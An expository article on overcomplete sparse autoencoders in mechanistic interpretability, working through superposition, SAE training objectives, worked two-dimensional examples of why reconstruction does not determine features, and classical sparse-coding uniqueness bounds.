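# Overcomplete sparse autoencoders and whether they recover a network's true features

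## What a sparse autoencoder is and why it is wider than its input

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another, usually much larger, network. For each input to that network, the SAE takes the resulting activity, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and rewrites it as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary of tens of thousands or more. SAEs are among the most popular tools in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network carries out. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies from language processing alone. Researchers hope that each dictionary vector stands for one thing the network represents, such as whether a text is in French, but an SAE can fit the activity very closely even when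 its vectors don't. Working out when they do takes both mathematics and experiments.

### Activations, directions and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of d numbers called activations. A language model produces one such list per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). Each list can be treated as a vector in a space of d dimensions. Any unit vector in that space is a direction, and its dot product with an activation vector measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, the coordinate axes have a special status and people call them neurons, though they are only d of the infinitely many directions in the space.

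Some neurons respond to roughly one property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves. Many other neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, and these are usually called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

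It is not settled why some neurons respond to several features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists several hypotheses. The network may store its features along orthogonal directions that don't line up with the neurons. Noise during training may spread one feature over several neurons. Or the network may have more features than neurons, so that some neurons must represent more than one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two features on two neurons to show that misalignment alone can produce the effect. Rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, and rotating them back restores the one-to-one match. Of these hypotheses, only the one with more features than neurons calls for an SAE dictionary wider than the space. If misalignment were the only cause, a dictionary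 of d vectors would be enough.

### The linear representation hypothesis

To get any further one needs an assumption about how a network stores the things it tracks. SAE research relies on a version of the linear representation hypothesis, under which every activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = Az

Here A is a matrix with d rows and n columns. Its columns a₁, …, aₙ are the feature directions, and z lists the values of the n true features for a given input. These values are non-negative because a feature is either absent or present to some degree. z is also sparse, meaning that at most k of its n entries are nonzero, with k far smaller than n. In a real network the equation can hold only approximately, and nobody knows A, z or even n, whereas in synthetic data the experimenter chooses all three.

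Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims, that activations decompose into separately understandable features and that each feature corresponds to a direction. The features may be very complicated functions of the input, since only the step from z to x has to be linear. Some of the evidence comes from older work on word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The architecture also gives a reason to expect linear features, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron there can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step.

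The term "feature" is harder to define. Cat and car seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures, but it's not easy to say why. Elhage and colleagues used the working definition that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they conceded that this is slightly circular.

### Superposition, and why sparse features make it affordable

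A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If n is greater than d, some feature directions must overlap, and this is superposition: the network encodes more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal. The price is interference. Suppose the feature directions have length 1 and a later layer reads feature i by taking the dot product of x with aᵢ. The result is

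aᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ) zⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

This sum is unwanted interference, and both geometry and sparsity help keep it small. The number of directions that fit into d dimensions with every pairwise overlap below a fixed tolerance grows exponentially in d. And if at most k features are active and none exceeds 1, the interference cannot exceed k times the largest overlap, no matter how many inactive features share the space.

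Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores x = z₁ − z₂. A decoder reads z₁ as ReLU(x) and z₂ as ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This decoder is exactly right when at most one feature is active. It fails when both are active, because x is then 0, just as it is when neither is active. With p = 0.01, that happens once in ten thousand inputs, whereas storing only z₁ and always guessing 0 for z₂ gives an error once in a hundred. A purely linear decoder does far worse, explaining at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. Recovering both features accurately from one dimension therefore depends on the decoder's nonlinearity as well as on sparsity.

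Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn such arrangements through training. They trained a small network to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a larger version of the experiment, a network trained without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

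In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how large the gain from superposition can be in nearly the same network, with the ReLU replaced by an odd power, t^r. Without superposition, the network can reduce its reconstruction error by an amount of order pd, where p is again the probability that a feature is active. With superposition, the reduction can reach order pd^r, provided that there are more than d^r features and p is no larger than about 1/d^r. For a cubic activation, that is an improvement by a factor of order d^2. All of this work concerns toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

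### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If activations have the form x = Az, an observer who sees only many samples of x has to find both the dictionary A and the sparse codes z. This problem is called dictionary learning, and people studied it before applying it to neural networks. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it on natural images to model what the visual cortex might be doing. They looked for a set of elementary patterns that could reproduce any image patch by combining a few patterns at a time. Their 1997 paper used an overcomplete set, which has more patterns than the patch has dimensions.

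In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on earlier work by Lee Sharkey and colleagues and applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. In October, Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion recorded activation vectors to decompose the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They had tried classic dictionary-learning algorithms but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it scales to that much data. They were also concerned that a powerful algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE has about the same computing power as one of the network's own layers.

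### The equations

An SAE has one hidden layer of m units. The encoder computes a code c from the activation vector x, and the decoder computes a reconstruction x̂ from the code:

c = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc + b′

W is an m-by-d matrix, D is a d-by-m matrix, b and b′ are constant offsets, and σ is an activation function that makes the code non-negative. Each hidden unit is a latent, a word that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use to keep the learned unit apart from the feature that people hope it represents. Column i of D is the decoder vector of latent i, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The columns together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over the recorded activations,

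‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(c)

where S is some measure of how far the code is from sparse and λ sets how much that counts against reconstruction error. Neither A nor z appears anywhere in this formula. As Lamsiyah and colleagues put it, the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and recovering a given underlying structure is a separate matter.

The 2023 papers used a ReLU for σ and the L1 penalty for S, which for a non-negative code is the sum of its entries. The SAE could reduce this penalty by shrinking every entry of c and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, so Cunningham and colleagues fixed the dictionary vectors at length 1. The penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage that no normalisation removes. For an input that is a single dictionary vector with amplitude s, the loss (s − c)² + λc is smallest at c = s − λ/2. The activation is therefore too small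 by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 gets an activation of zero.

Later designs avoid shrinking the values of active latents by separating the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of their size. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Every input then gets the same number of active latents, however simple or complicated it is. BatchTopK instead fixes the total across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Encoder outputs above θ pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. The loss penalises the number of active latents, known as L0. Because this number changes in jumps, it has no usable gradient, so training relies on straight-through estimators,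 which substitute an approximate gradient at the jump.

### How wide and how sparse in practice

Current SAEs are much wider than their inputs. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven language models with d between 2,048 and 5,120. The standard width is 16 times d, or about 32,000 latents for the smallest models and 80,000 for the largest. For two mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parts, the team also released SAEs 64 times as wide as d. All of these SAEs use TopK with 50 or 100 active latents. McDougall and colleagues' SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models have widths from 16,000 to a million and targets of 10 to 150 active latents. In the model card for one of these releases, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google's developers generally recommend a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60. The experiments in *Inference and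 learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) use up to 524,288 latents for Gemma-2-2B activations, about 228 times their d of 2,304.

On a typical input, well under one per cent of the latents are active. This may be too few. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) puts the correct number of active latents (L0) for one layer of Gemma-2-2B at around 200 to 250, while most of the public SAEs in the study had fewer than 100.

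### Why the dictionary has to be overcomplete

Suppose a layer with d = 1,000 dimensions encodes n = 5,000 features. An SAE with 1,000 latents can match at most 1,000 of them one to one, leaving at least 4,000 without their own latent. More training data or a better optimiser would not change this. If the aim is one latent per feature, the number of latents, m, must be at least n. Under superposition n is greater than d, so m must also be greater than d.

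A dictionary can reproduce every activation exactly even if it is missing some of the network's features. Any 1,000 linearly independent vectors span a 1,000-dimensional space, so if the coefficients can be positive or negative, some combination of the vectors equals any given activation. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, achieves this when it keeps all the components. But a feature whose direction is missing from the dictionary has to be encoded as a combination of several other vectors, perhaps hundreds. Those vectors then take part in many features at once, so polysemanticity would remain in the new coordinate system.

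Since nobody knows n for a real network, people choose m based on their computing budget and by inspecting the results. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes a common pattern in SAEs trained at several nested widths: narrow ones tend to capture broad, widely reused latents, and wide ones more specific concepts. Choosing a larger m as a precaution therefore carries a risk, because several narrower latents may replace one broad one.

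Overcompleteness also creates a difficulty that a narrow dictionary doesn't have. Given the dictionary D, finding the code c means solving Dc = x, which is d equations in m unknowns. If m exceeds d and a solution exists, there are infinitely many, and they differ in at least m − d independent ways. Bricken and colleagues compare the task to inverting a very rectangular matrix and call it "kind of miraculous" that it can be done at all. It is possible because the code is known to be sparse. Even then, finding the sparsest exact solution is NP-hard in general, so an SAE's single pass through the encoder can only approximate it.

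### Three vectors in a plane

The ambiguity is easy to see in two dimensions. Take three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The vectors a₁, a₂ and a₃ sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three entries of a code doesn't change the point it represents. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both give a₁, because 1.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 0.5a₃ = a₁ + 0.5(a₁ + a₂ + a₃) = a₁. In general, (1 + t, t, t) gives a₁ for every number t.

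Reconstruction error is zero for all of these codes, so it can't be used to choose between them, but sparsity can. The code (1, 0, 0) has one active entry and an L1 norm of 1, while (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) has three active entries and an L1 norm of 2.5. Requiring non-negative entries also rules out t below zero, and with it codes such as (0, −1, −1). A simple encoder can compute the right code in one step. The dot products of a₁ with the three vectors are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0).

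Whether (1, 0, 0) is the right code depends on the network. If the true features had the values 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on this input, the preference for sparsity would select the wrong code, and we could not detect the mistake from x. For these three vectors, all codes for a given point differ by a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so only one non-negative code contains a zero, and that code also has the smallest L1 norm. Choosing it therefore gives the true values as long as at least one of the three features is inactive on every input. If all three can be active at once, no method can always recover the true values from x because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the code (1, 1, 1) maps to the origin, as does the empty code.

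The example also assumes that the SAE already has the three vectors. In practice, it must learn them from the same data, and several different dictionaries may fit that data equally well.

### What counts as success

Descriptions of SAEs tend to run together three aims that can come apart, and it is worth keeping them separate.

A single latent is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept, as a human reader would understand it. One way to score this comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who had a language model read passages on which a latent was active, write a short description, and use it to predict the latent's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For the first five latents of one dictionary, scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, and the highest-scoring one responded to the number 5 but also, more weakly, to personal names. On average,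 the latents scored well above neurons and principal components, though the advantage nearly disappeared by the final layer.

A code is disentangled if each underlying factor of the data has its own separate unit. Disentanglement is a property of the whole set of latents, and monosemantic latents don't guarantee it. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents were active on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". If the presence of an apostrophe is one factor of the data, this dictionary splits it across several units, even though each unit is easy to describe.

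Recovery means that the latents agree with the true features, the variables that the network itself encodes. Cunningham and colleagues state the aim for directions: every network feature should have a dictionary vector pointing approximately the same way. Full recovery also requires the activations of the latents to match the values in z. Neither of the other two properties implies it. Imagine a network that sees rectangles of width w and height h, always at least as wide as they are tall, and stores w + h along a direction u and w − h along a direction v at right angles to u. Its activation vector is

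(w + h)u + (w − h)v = w(u + v) + h(u − v)

A dictionary containing u + v and u − v reconstructs the activation perfectly, with one latent for width and one for height. Those factors generated the data, so the code is disentangled, and both latents are monosemantic. But if the later layers use only the sum and difference of width and height, the dictionary does not recover the network's variables.

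An SAE can also recover a network's true features and still have a latent that looks polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on either A or B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. The network's only variable is then "A or B". An SAE that recovered it faithfully would have a latent that responds to two unrelated inputs, and a reader looking for monosemantic latents would count that as a failure.

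Researchers cannot directly check whether an SAE has recovered a real network's true features, because they have no list of those features to compare with. They can instead train the same SAE again from different random starting weights and check whether it learns the same latents. This agreement between runs is called stability. A method guaranteed to recover the true features would learn the same dictionary every time, apart from the order and scale of the latents. If two runs produce dictionaries that differ in any other way, at least one is wrong, so the method does not have that guarantee.

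Agreement between separate runs doesn't show that their result is correct, because the runs share a loss function and therefore its biases. Shrinkage is the simplest case. A hundred runs with the same L1 penalty would agree on the same activation, too small by λ/2. The loss can also bias which directions the runs learn. In the rectangle example, with every dictionary vector scaled to length 1, the width-and-height dictionary has a lower L1 penalty than the network's own pair of directions whenever h is less than about 0.41 times w. On a dataset of long, thin rectangles, it would therefore have the lower loss in every run.

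## Why accurate reconstruction does not determine the features

In the earlier example, the three vectors a₁, a₂ and a₃ are at 120 degrees to one another. Whether a learner can find them from the points x alone depends on how many of the three features are active at once.

### Two active features in a plane

Suppose that every input activates two of the three features, with positive values that vary from input to input. The points that a₁ and a₂ produce fill the 120-degree wedge between them. The other pairs fill the other two wedges, so the data cover the whole plane. Now turn all three vectors by the same angle, whatever it is. The turned vectors also divide the plane into three wedges, and every point is a non-negative combination of the two vectors that border its wedge. The wrong dictionary therefore reconstructs all the data perfectly with at most two active latents, just as the right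 one does. (A single ReLU pass can't compute these codes exactly, but that is equally true for the right dictionary.)

Rotating a₁, a₂ and a₃ by 60 degrees, for instance, gives −a₃, −a₁ and −a₂. Because a₁, a₂ and a₃ sum to zero, the point 2a₁ + a₂ can also be written as 2(−a₃) + (−a₂). Both codes have two active entries that sum to 3, so at this point they have the same L0 and the same L1 penalty.

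Averaged over all the data, the L1 penalty usually favours one of the two dictionaries, but not always the right one. Let s be the larger and t the smaller of the two active values. The code in the true dictionary sums to s + t, and the code in the turned dictionary sums to 2s − t. The penalty therefore favours the true dictionary only if the mean of t is less than half the mean of s. If both values always equal 1, the penalty favours the turned dictionary, which needs only one latent with activation 1, for a sum of 1 instead of 2. If the data are spread evenly over all directions, turning a whole SAE, encoder and decoder together, leaves its average loss unchanged under any penalty on the code, so collecting more data would not show which dictionary is right.

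The plane is an extreme case, because two active features are enough to span it. In a layer with thousands of dimensions and perhaps a hundred active features, the data occupy only low-dimensional subspaces, whose positions carry information about the dictionary. Still, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that even noiseless data identify the true dictionary only under strong structural assumptions.

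### One active feature, and the effect of spare latents

If only one of the three features is active at a time, the data lie on three rays from the origin. An SAE that may use one latent per input has to put a decoder vector on each ray, so a plot of the data would show the dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a uniqueness theorem that applies to this case when the SAE has exactly as many latents as features and its encoder and decoder share one weight matrix. If no two feature directions have a positive dot product, the only optimal weights are the true directions, up to order, in the limit where two features are almost never active together.

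The ambiguity returns once the SAE may use more latents than there are active features. With two latents, −a₂ and −a₃ together reproduce a₁. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version for a single direction v. Choose any direction u at right angles to v and any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and let two decoder vectors be

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u, d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

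An SAE can reconstruct a feature with unit direction v using two latents whose decoder vectors are (cos θ)v + (sin θ)u and (cos θ)v − (sin θ)u, where u is any unit vector perpendicular to v and θ is any angle below 90°. When both latents are equally active, their u components cancel and only v remains. To reproduce sv, each latent needs an activation of s/(2 cos θ). Any choice of θ and u works, so infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct this direction perfectly whenever K is at least 2. The active decoder vectors of one such SAE can even be nearly perpendicular to those of another. An L1 penalty favors decoder vectors that point along v, because the activations sum to s/cos θ, which is smallest when θ is 0.

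Something similar happens in real language models. Some have massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, and these can put most of a layer's variance along one direction. In the middle layer of GPT-2 that Delisle and Tan studied, one direction accounted for about 97% of the variance. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents from different random starting weights and ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose when each one was removed. On average, only 6.4% of the top 50 latents in one run had a close match in another. Adding an L1 penalty raised this to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%.

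So the choice of penalty can determine which of several equally accurate dictionaries an SAE learns. The number of partly aligned latents rose from about 65 to about 1,300 per run, and most of them now matched between runs. This does not quite fit the argument for a single direction, which would suggest that one latent along the dominant direction would replace them.

### Features that always occur together

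Sparse data don't help with a pair of features that always occur together in the same proportion. Suppose z₂ = r z₁ on every input. The pair then contributes

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = z₁(a₁ + r a₂)

and the data contain no trace of a₁ or a₂ apart from this one combined direction. The vectors a₁ + r w and a₂ − w fit equally well for any w, because their weighted sum is the same. A single latent along a₁ + r a₂ fits too, and it is sparser. If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and r is 1, separate latents have a total activation of 2z₁, while the merged latent needs only √2 z₁. Both L0 and L1 therefore favour the merged latent, however much data the SAE sees. Only inputs on which the features come apart could reveal the two directions.

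Letting the proportion vary may not be enough. If a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1) are always active together, and the ratio z₂/z₁ ranges from ½ to 2, all the data lie between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). A dictionary of those two vectors, scaled to length 1, reconstructs every point with non-negative activations. At (1, 1) these activations sum to about 1.49, compared with 2 with a₁ and a₂, so the L1 penalty again favours the wrong dictionary.

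*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which two separately trained SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes. One condition implies that no two latents always occur together, which excludes such pairs from the SAE's codes but not from the network's features. Two SAEs that have both merged a₁ and a₂ into one latent can therefore meet this condition and agree with each other, although neither contains a₁ or a₂.

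### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

These examples are cases of a wider problem that researchers studied before SAEs became popular. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn disentangled representations of arbitrary data from unlabelled observations alone.

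The theorem assumes at least two statistically independent factors, z = (z₁, z₂, …). Their distribution has a density, so no single value of a factor has positive probability. The process that turns the factors into the observation x can take any form, linear or nonlinear. Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z and, almost everywhere, each entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z.

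The proof builds f in three steps:

1. Stretch and squeeze each factor separately until it has a standard normal distribution.
2. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. Independent standard normal variables form a cloud that is the same in every direction, so the rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged.
3. Undo the first step, which gives each coordinate its original distribution.

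For example, let two factors be uniform between 0 and 1, and take the point (0.5, 0.84). The first step gives roughly (0, 1), a clockwise rotation by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and the last step gives (0.76, 0.76). If only the second factor changes, from 0.84 to 0.5, the result is (0.5, 0.5), so both new coordinates change.

Suppose a second world has f(z) as its real factors, and its observations are produced by inverting f and then following the same process as in the first world. Observations from the two worlds then have identical distributions, so a method given only observations must return the same representation in both. If each unit of that representation tracks one factor in the first world, each unit depends on all the factors in the second.

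SAE research makes two assumptions that the theorem does not: sparsity and a linear decoder. A sparse feature is exactly zero on most inputs, so its distribution has no density and the theorem doesn't apply to it. With sparse features, the rotation in the second step can also make the code less sparse. If two perpendicular features are never active together, the data lie on two rays, and rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees means that every nonzero point needs two active latents instead of one. The linear decoder matters because f is usually nonlinear. A decoder that has to undo f before applying a linear map is then nonlinear too, so an SAE could not represent it. Linearity alone would not be enough to determine the features, since f is just a rotation when the factors are normally distributed.

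These assumptions make recovery possible, but they don't guarantee it. The pair of features that always occur together remains ambiguous, even though it is linear and can be arbitrarily rare. The assumptions must also be true of the network under study, not just built into the SAE. Locatello and colleagues make the general point that a method needs a bias towards particular solutions, and that the data must have the structure that makes those solutions correct. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives a more hopeful reading of this point, which is that structure in real data may favour the disentangled solution in practice.

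Their experiments gave little sign that this happens by itself. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods based on variational autoencoders, which here compressed each image into ten variables. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not reliably pick out the good models without labels. None of the six methods relied on a wide, sparse code, so the experiments do not test the SAE approach directly.

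### Zero loss without the true features

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse what reconstruction can determine when the linear representation hypothesis does hold. They assume that features are independent and very rare. Their loss is the squared reconstruction error alone, so the only source of sparsity is the activation function σ. Leaving out the offsets, they show that the loss is approximately

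Σ ωᵢ ‖aᵢ − Dσ(Waᵢ)‖², summed over all true features i.

The weight ωᵢ is the probability that feature i is the only active one, multiplied by the average of zᵢ² when it is active. This follows from grouping the inputs by their number of active features. Inputs with none contribute no error, and inputs with one give the sum above. If each feature is active with probability p, inputs with two or more have probability of order p², which is negligible when p is small enough.

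The more features there are, the smaller their activation probability must be for the approximation to hold, because the number of possible pairs grows with n². In the same researchers' synthetic benchmark, 1,000 features are each active 1% of the time. An average input has ten active features, and only about one input in 2,000 has fewer than two, so the approximation leaves out nearly all of the data. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may become much worse at moderate sparsity.

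Within the approximation, the loss is zero exactly when

aᵢ = Dσ(Waᵢ) for every i.

One near-solution uses the true directions as both encoder rows and decoder vectors and leaves the remaining latents unused. Its loss is of order pμ², where μ is the largest dot product between two different feature directions. But the condition requires only that the active latents add up to aᵢ, and many other sets of latents can do that.

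Two features and three latents are enough to show this. Let a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and let the decoder vectors be u = (1, 1)/√2, v = (1, −1)/√2 and −v. Use the same three vectors as encoder rows, followed by a ReLU. Then

a₁ = (u + v)/√2, a₂ = (u − v)/√2

The latent for u is active on both features, and every decoder vector is at least 45 degrees away from every true direction. The reconstruction is still perfect, even when both features are active at once. The latents for v and −v supply the positive and negative amounts of v respectively, so together they work like one latent without a ReLU. The full loss is zero here, not just its approximation. Tang and colleagues show a similar result from training. With four known feature directions, the loss came close to zero, but the learned encoder and decoder directions matched none of them.

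On the three rays, one active feature at a time was enough to determine the dictionary, but each input there could use only one latent, while a₁ here uses two. A limit of one active latent would exclude this solution, and an L1 penalty would penalize it more, since the code for a₁ sums to √2 instead of 1. The zero-loss theorem is therefore strongest as an argument against treating low reconstruction error as evidence of recovery. It is a much weaker argument against SAEs with a tight limit on active latents, and TopK SAEs did recover most of the true features in the benchmark.

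### One latent for two features

An SAE may also fail to reach a low loss. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the same two perpendicular features, equal weights ω₁ = ω₂ = 1, and only two latents. The first latent has encoder row (1, 1) and decoder vector (½, ½). The second is dead, or never active, and its weights are all zero. The first latent has an activation of 1 on either feature, so the SAE outputs (½, ½) for both. Each feature has a squared error of ½, so the total loss is 1, although one latent per feature would reduce it to 0.

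At this point, changing the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. Neither can changing the encoder alone, as long as the same latents stay active on the same features. Such a point is called a partial minimum, a term from work on biconvex functions. *Biconvex sets and optimization with biconvex functions* (Gorski, Pfeuffer and Klamroth, 2007) defines these as functions of two groups of variables that are convex in each group while the other stays fixed. The approximate SAE loss is biconvex in W and D as long as the set of active latents for each feature does not change.

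A partial minimum may not be a local minimum, because training changes the encoder and decoder at the same time. For example, take one feature with a single encoder weight w, a single decoder weight v, and loss (1 − vw)². At v = w = 0 the loss is 1, and changing either weight alone leaves it at 1. Setting both to 0.1 lowers it to 0.98. *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* (2016) describes how, more generally, the loss can still fall from a partial minimum if several layers change together or if the network crosses into a region with different active units.

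Whether the two-feature example is a local minimum depends on the activation function. Tang and colleagues keep only the most active latent. After any small change to the weights, the first latent is still the most active on both features, so the second still has no effect, and one latent alone cannot bring the loss below 1. The point is therefore a local minimum, though a flat one. With a plain ReLU, both latents can be active together. Giving the second latent the encoder row (0.1, −0.1) and the decoder vector (0.1, −0.1) lowers the loss to about 0.98, and smaller changes of the same kind also lower it, so the point is a saddle.

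The partial minimum also depends on the weights being equal. Suppose that ω₁ is 3 and ω₂ is 1. If the latent still responds equally to both features, its best decoder vector is (¾, ¼). The loss then falls if the encoder responds more to the first feature and less to the second, so this is no longer even a partial minimum. For any positive responses, the best decoder vector favours the heavier feature by a larger ratio than the encoder does, while the best encoder for a given decoder vector has the same ratio as that vector. The two ratios cannot match until the response to the lighter feature has dropped to zero.

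The two-feature case with perpendicular features and unequal weights is a counterexample to the paper's more general theorem as stated. Under that theorem, whenever an encoder can divide the features among the latents, with several features assigned to at least one latent, some partial minimum with positive loss has that division. The proof shows that the loss has zero slope when an encoder row changes length, but it doesn't show this for changes in direction.

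Even with a corrected theorem, we would know little about how often training ends at such points. Every global minimum is also a partial minimum, so an algorithm that finds partial minima could be finding good or bad ones. Tang and colleagues say that they have no guarantees about where gradient-based training converges. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and resetting dead latents after 5,000 steps gave a lower final loss than ordinary training. Dead latents were evidently keeping the loss higher, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the SAE was stuck at a minimum or still improving slowly when training stopped after 30,000 steps.

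## What the theory of dictionary learning guarantees

Signal processing researchers worked out conditions under which sparsity removes this kind of ambiguity long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In the simplest case, the dictionary is already known and only the codes have to be found.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that they can sum to zero with nonzero weights. The three vectors at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, because no two are dependent but all three add to zero. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so an overcomplete dictionary has a spark of at most d + 1.

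If the spark exceeds 2k, no point can have two different codes with at most k active latents each. If c and c′ are two such codes for the same point, then Dc = Dc′, so D(c − c′) = 0, and c − c′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If c and c′ differed, these entries would be the weights of a dependent set of at most 2k vectors, which the dictionary doesn't have. The converse also holds if codes may have negative entries. Any dependent set of 2k or fewer vectors has a weighted sum equal to zero, with weights that are not all zero. Splitting this sum into two groups of at most k terms and moving one group to the other side of the equation gives two different sparse codes for the same point.

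A dictionary with random Gaussian entries has a spark of d + 1 with probability one (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*). With d = 768, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, every code with up to 384 active latents is therefore unique, however wide the dictionary.

A trained network may learn very different directions. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues sometimes stored two features along opposite directions. Such a pair has a spark of 2, which is too low for the theorem to guarantee a unique code even with one active feature. However, the theorem allows negative activations, which SAEs do not, so its condition is stricter than SAEs need. Non-negative codes are unique for an opposite pair with one active feature, and for the three vectors at 120 degrees with two active features.

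### The limits of coherence

Computing the spark is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code, which is NP-hard. It is much easier to compute the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different vectors of the dictionary, and this gives a lower bound on the spark. Scale all the vectors to length 1, and suppose that p of them sum to zero with weights w₁, …, wₚ, of which w₁ is the largest in absolute value. Taking the dot product of this sum with the first vector gives

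|w₁| ≤ μ(|w₂| + … + |wₚ|) ≤ (p − 1) μ |w₁|

so p must be at least 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ too, and codes with k active entries are unique whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Bruckstein and colleagues show that the same condition makes the code easy to find. Minimising the L1 norm over all exact codes gives the right one, and so does orthogonal matching pursuit. This greedy method repeatedly adds the vector that most reduces the remaining error, then refits all the weights.

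Unfortunately, a wide dictionary can't have a very small coherence. According to the Welch bound, m unit vectors in d dimensions have a coherence of at least

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For d = 768 and m = 12,288 (16 times d), this is about 0.035. The condition then becomes k < 14.8, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active latents, even for the best possible dictionary of this size. In a random dictionary, the largest of the 75 million pairwise similarities is typically about 0.2, which allows only two or three active latents.

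Larger models have the same problem, because for wide dictionaries the best possible limit grows only as about √d/2. For the Qwen-Scope SAEs with 16 times as many latents as dimensions, a guarantee could cover at most 23 active latents at the smallest d and 37 at the largest, but these SAEs use 50 or 100.

Reconstruction error makes the limit stricter still. If some k-sparse code reproduces a point to within a distance ε, Bruckstein and colleagues guarantee that L1 minimisation finds a code close to that one when k < (1 + 1/μ)/4. In the example with d = 768, this allows at most seven active latents. With seven, the guarantee allows an error of up to about 8ε in the code.

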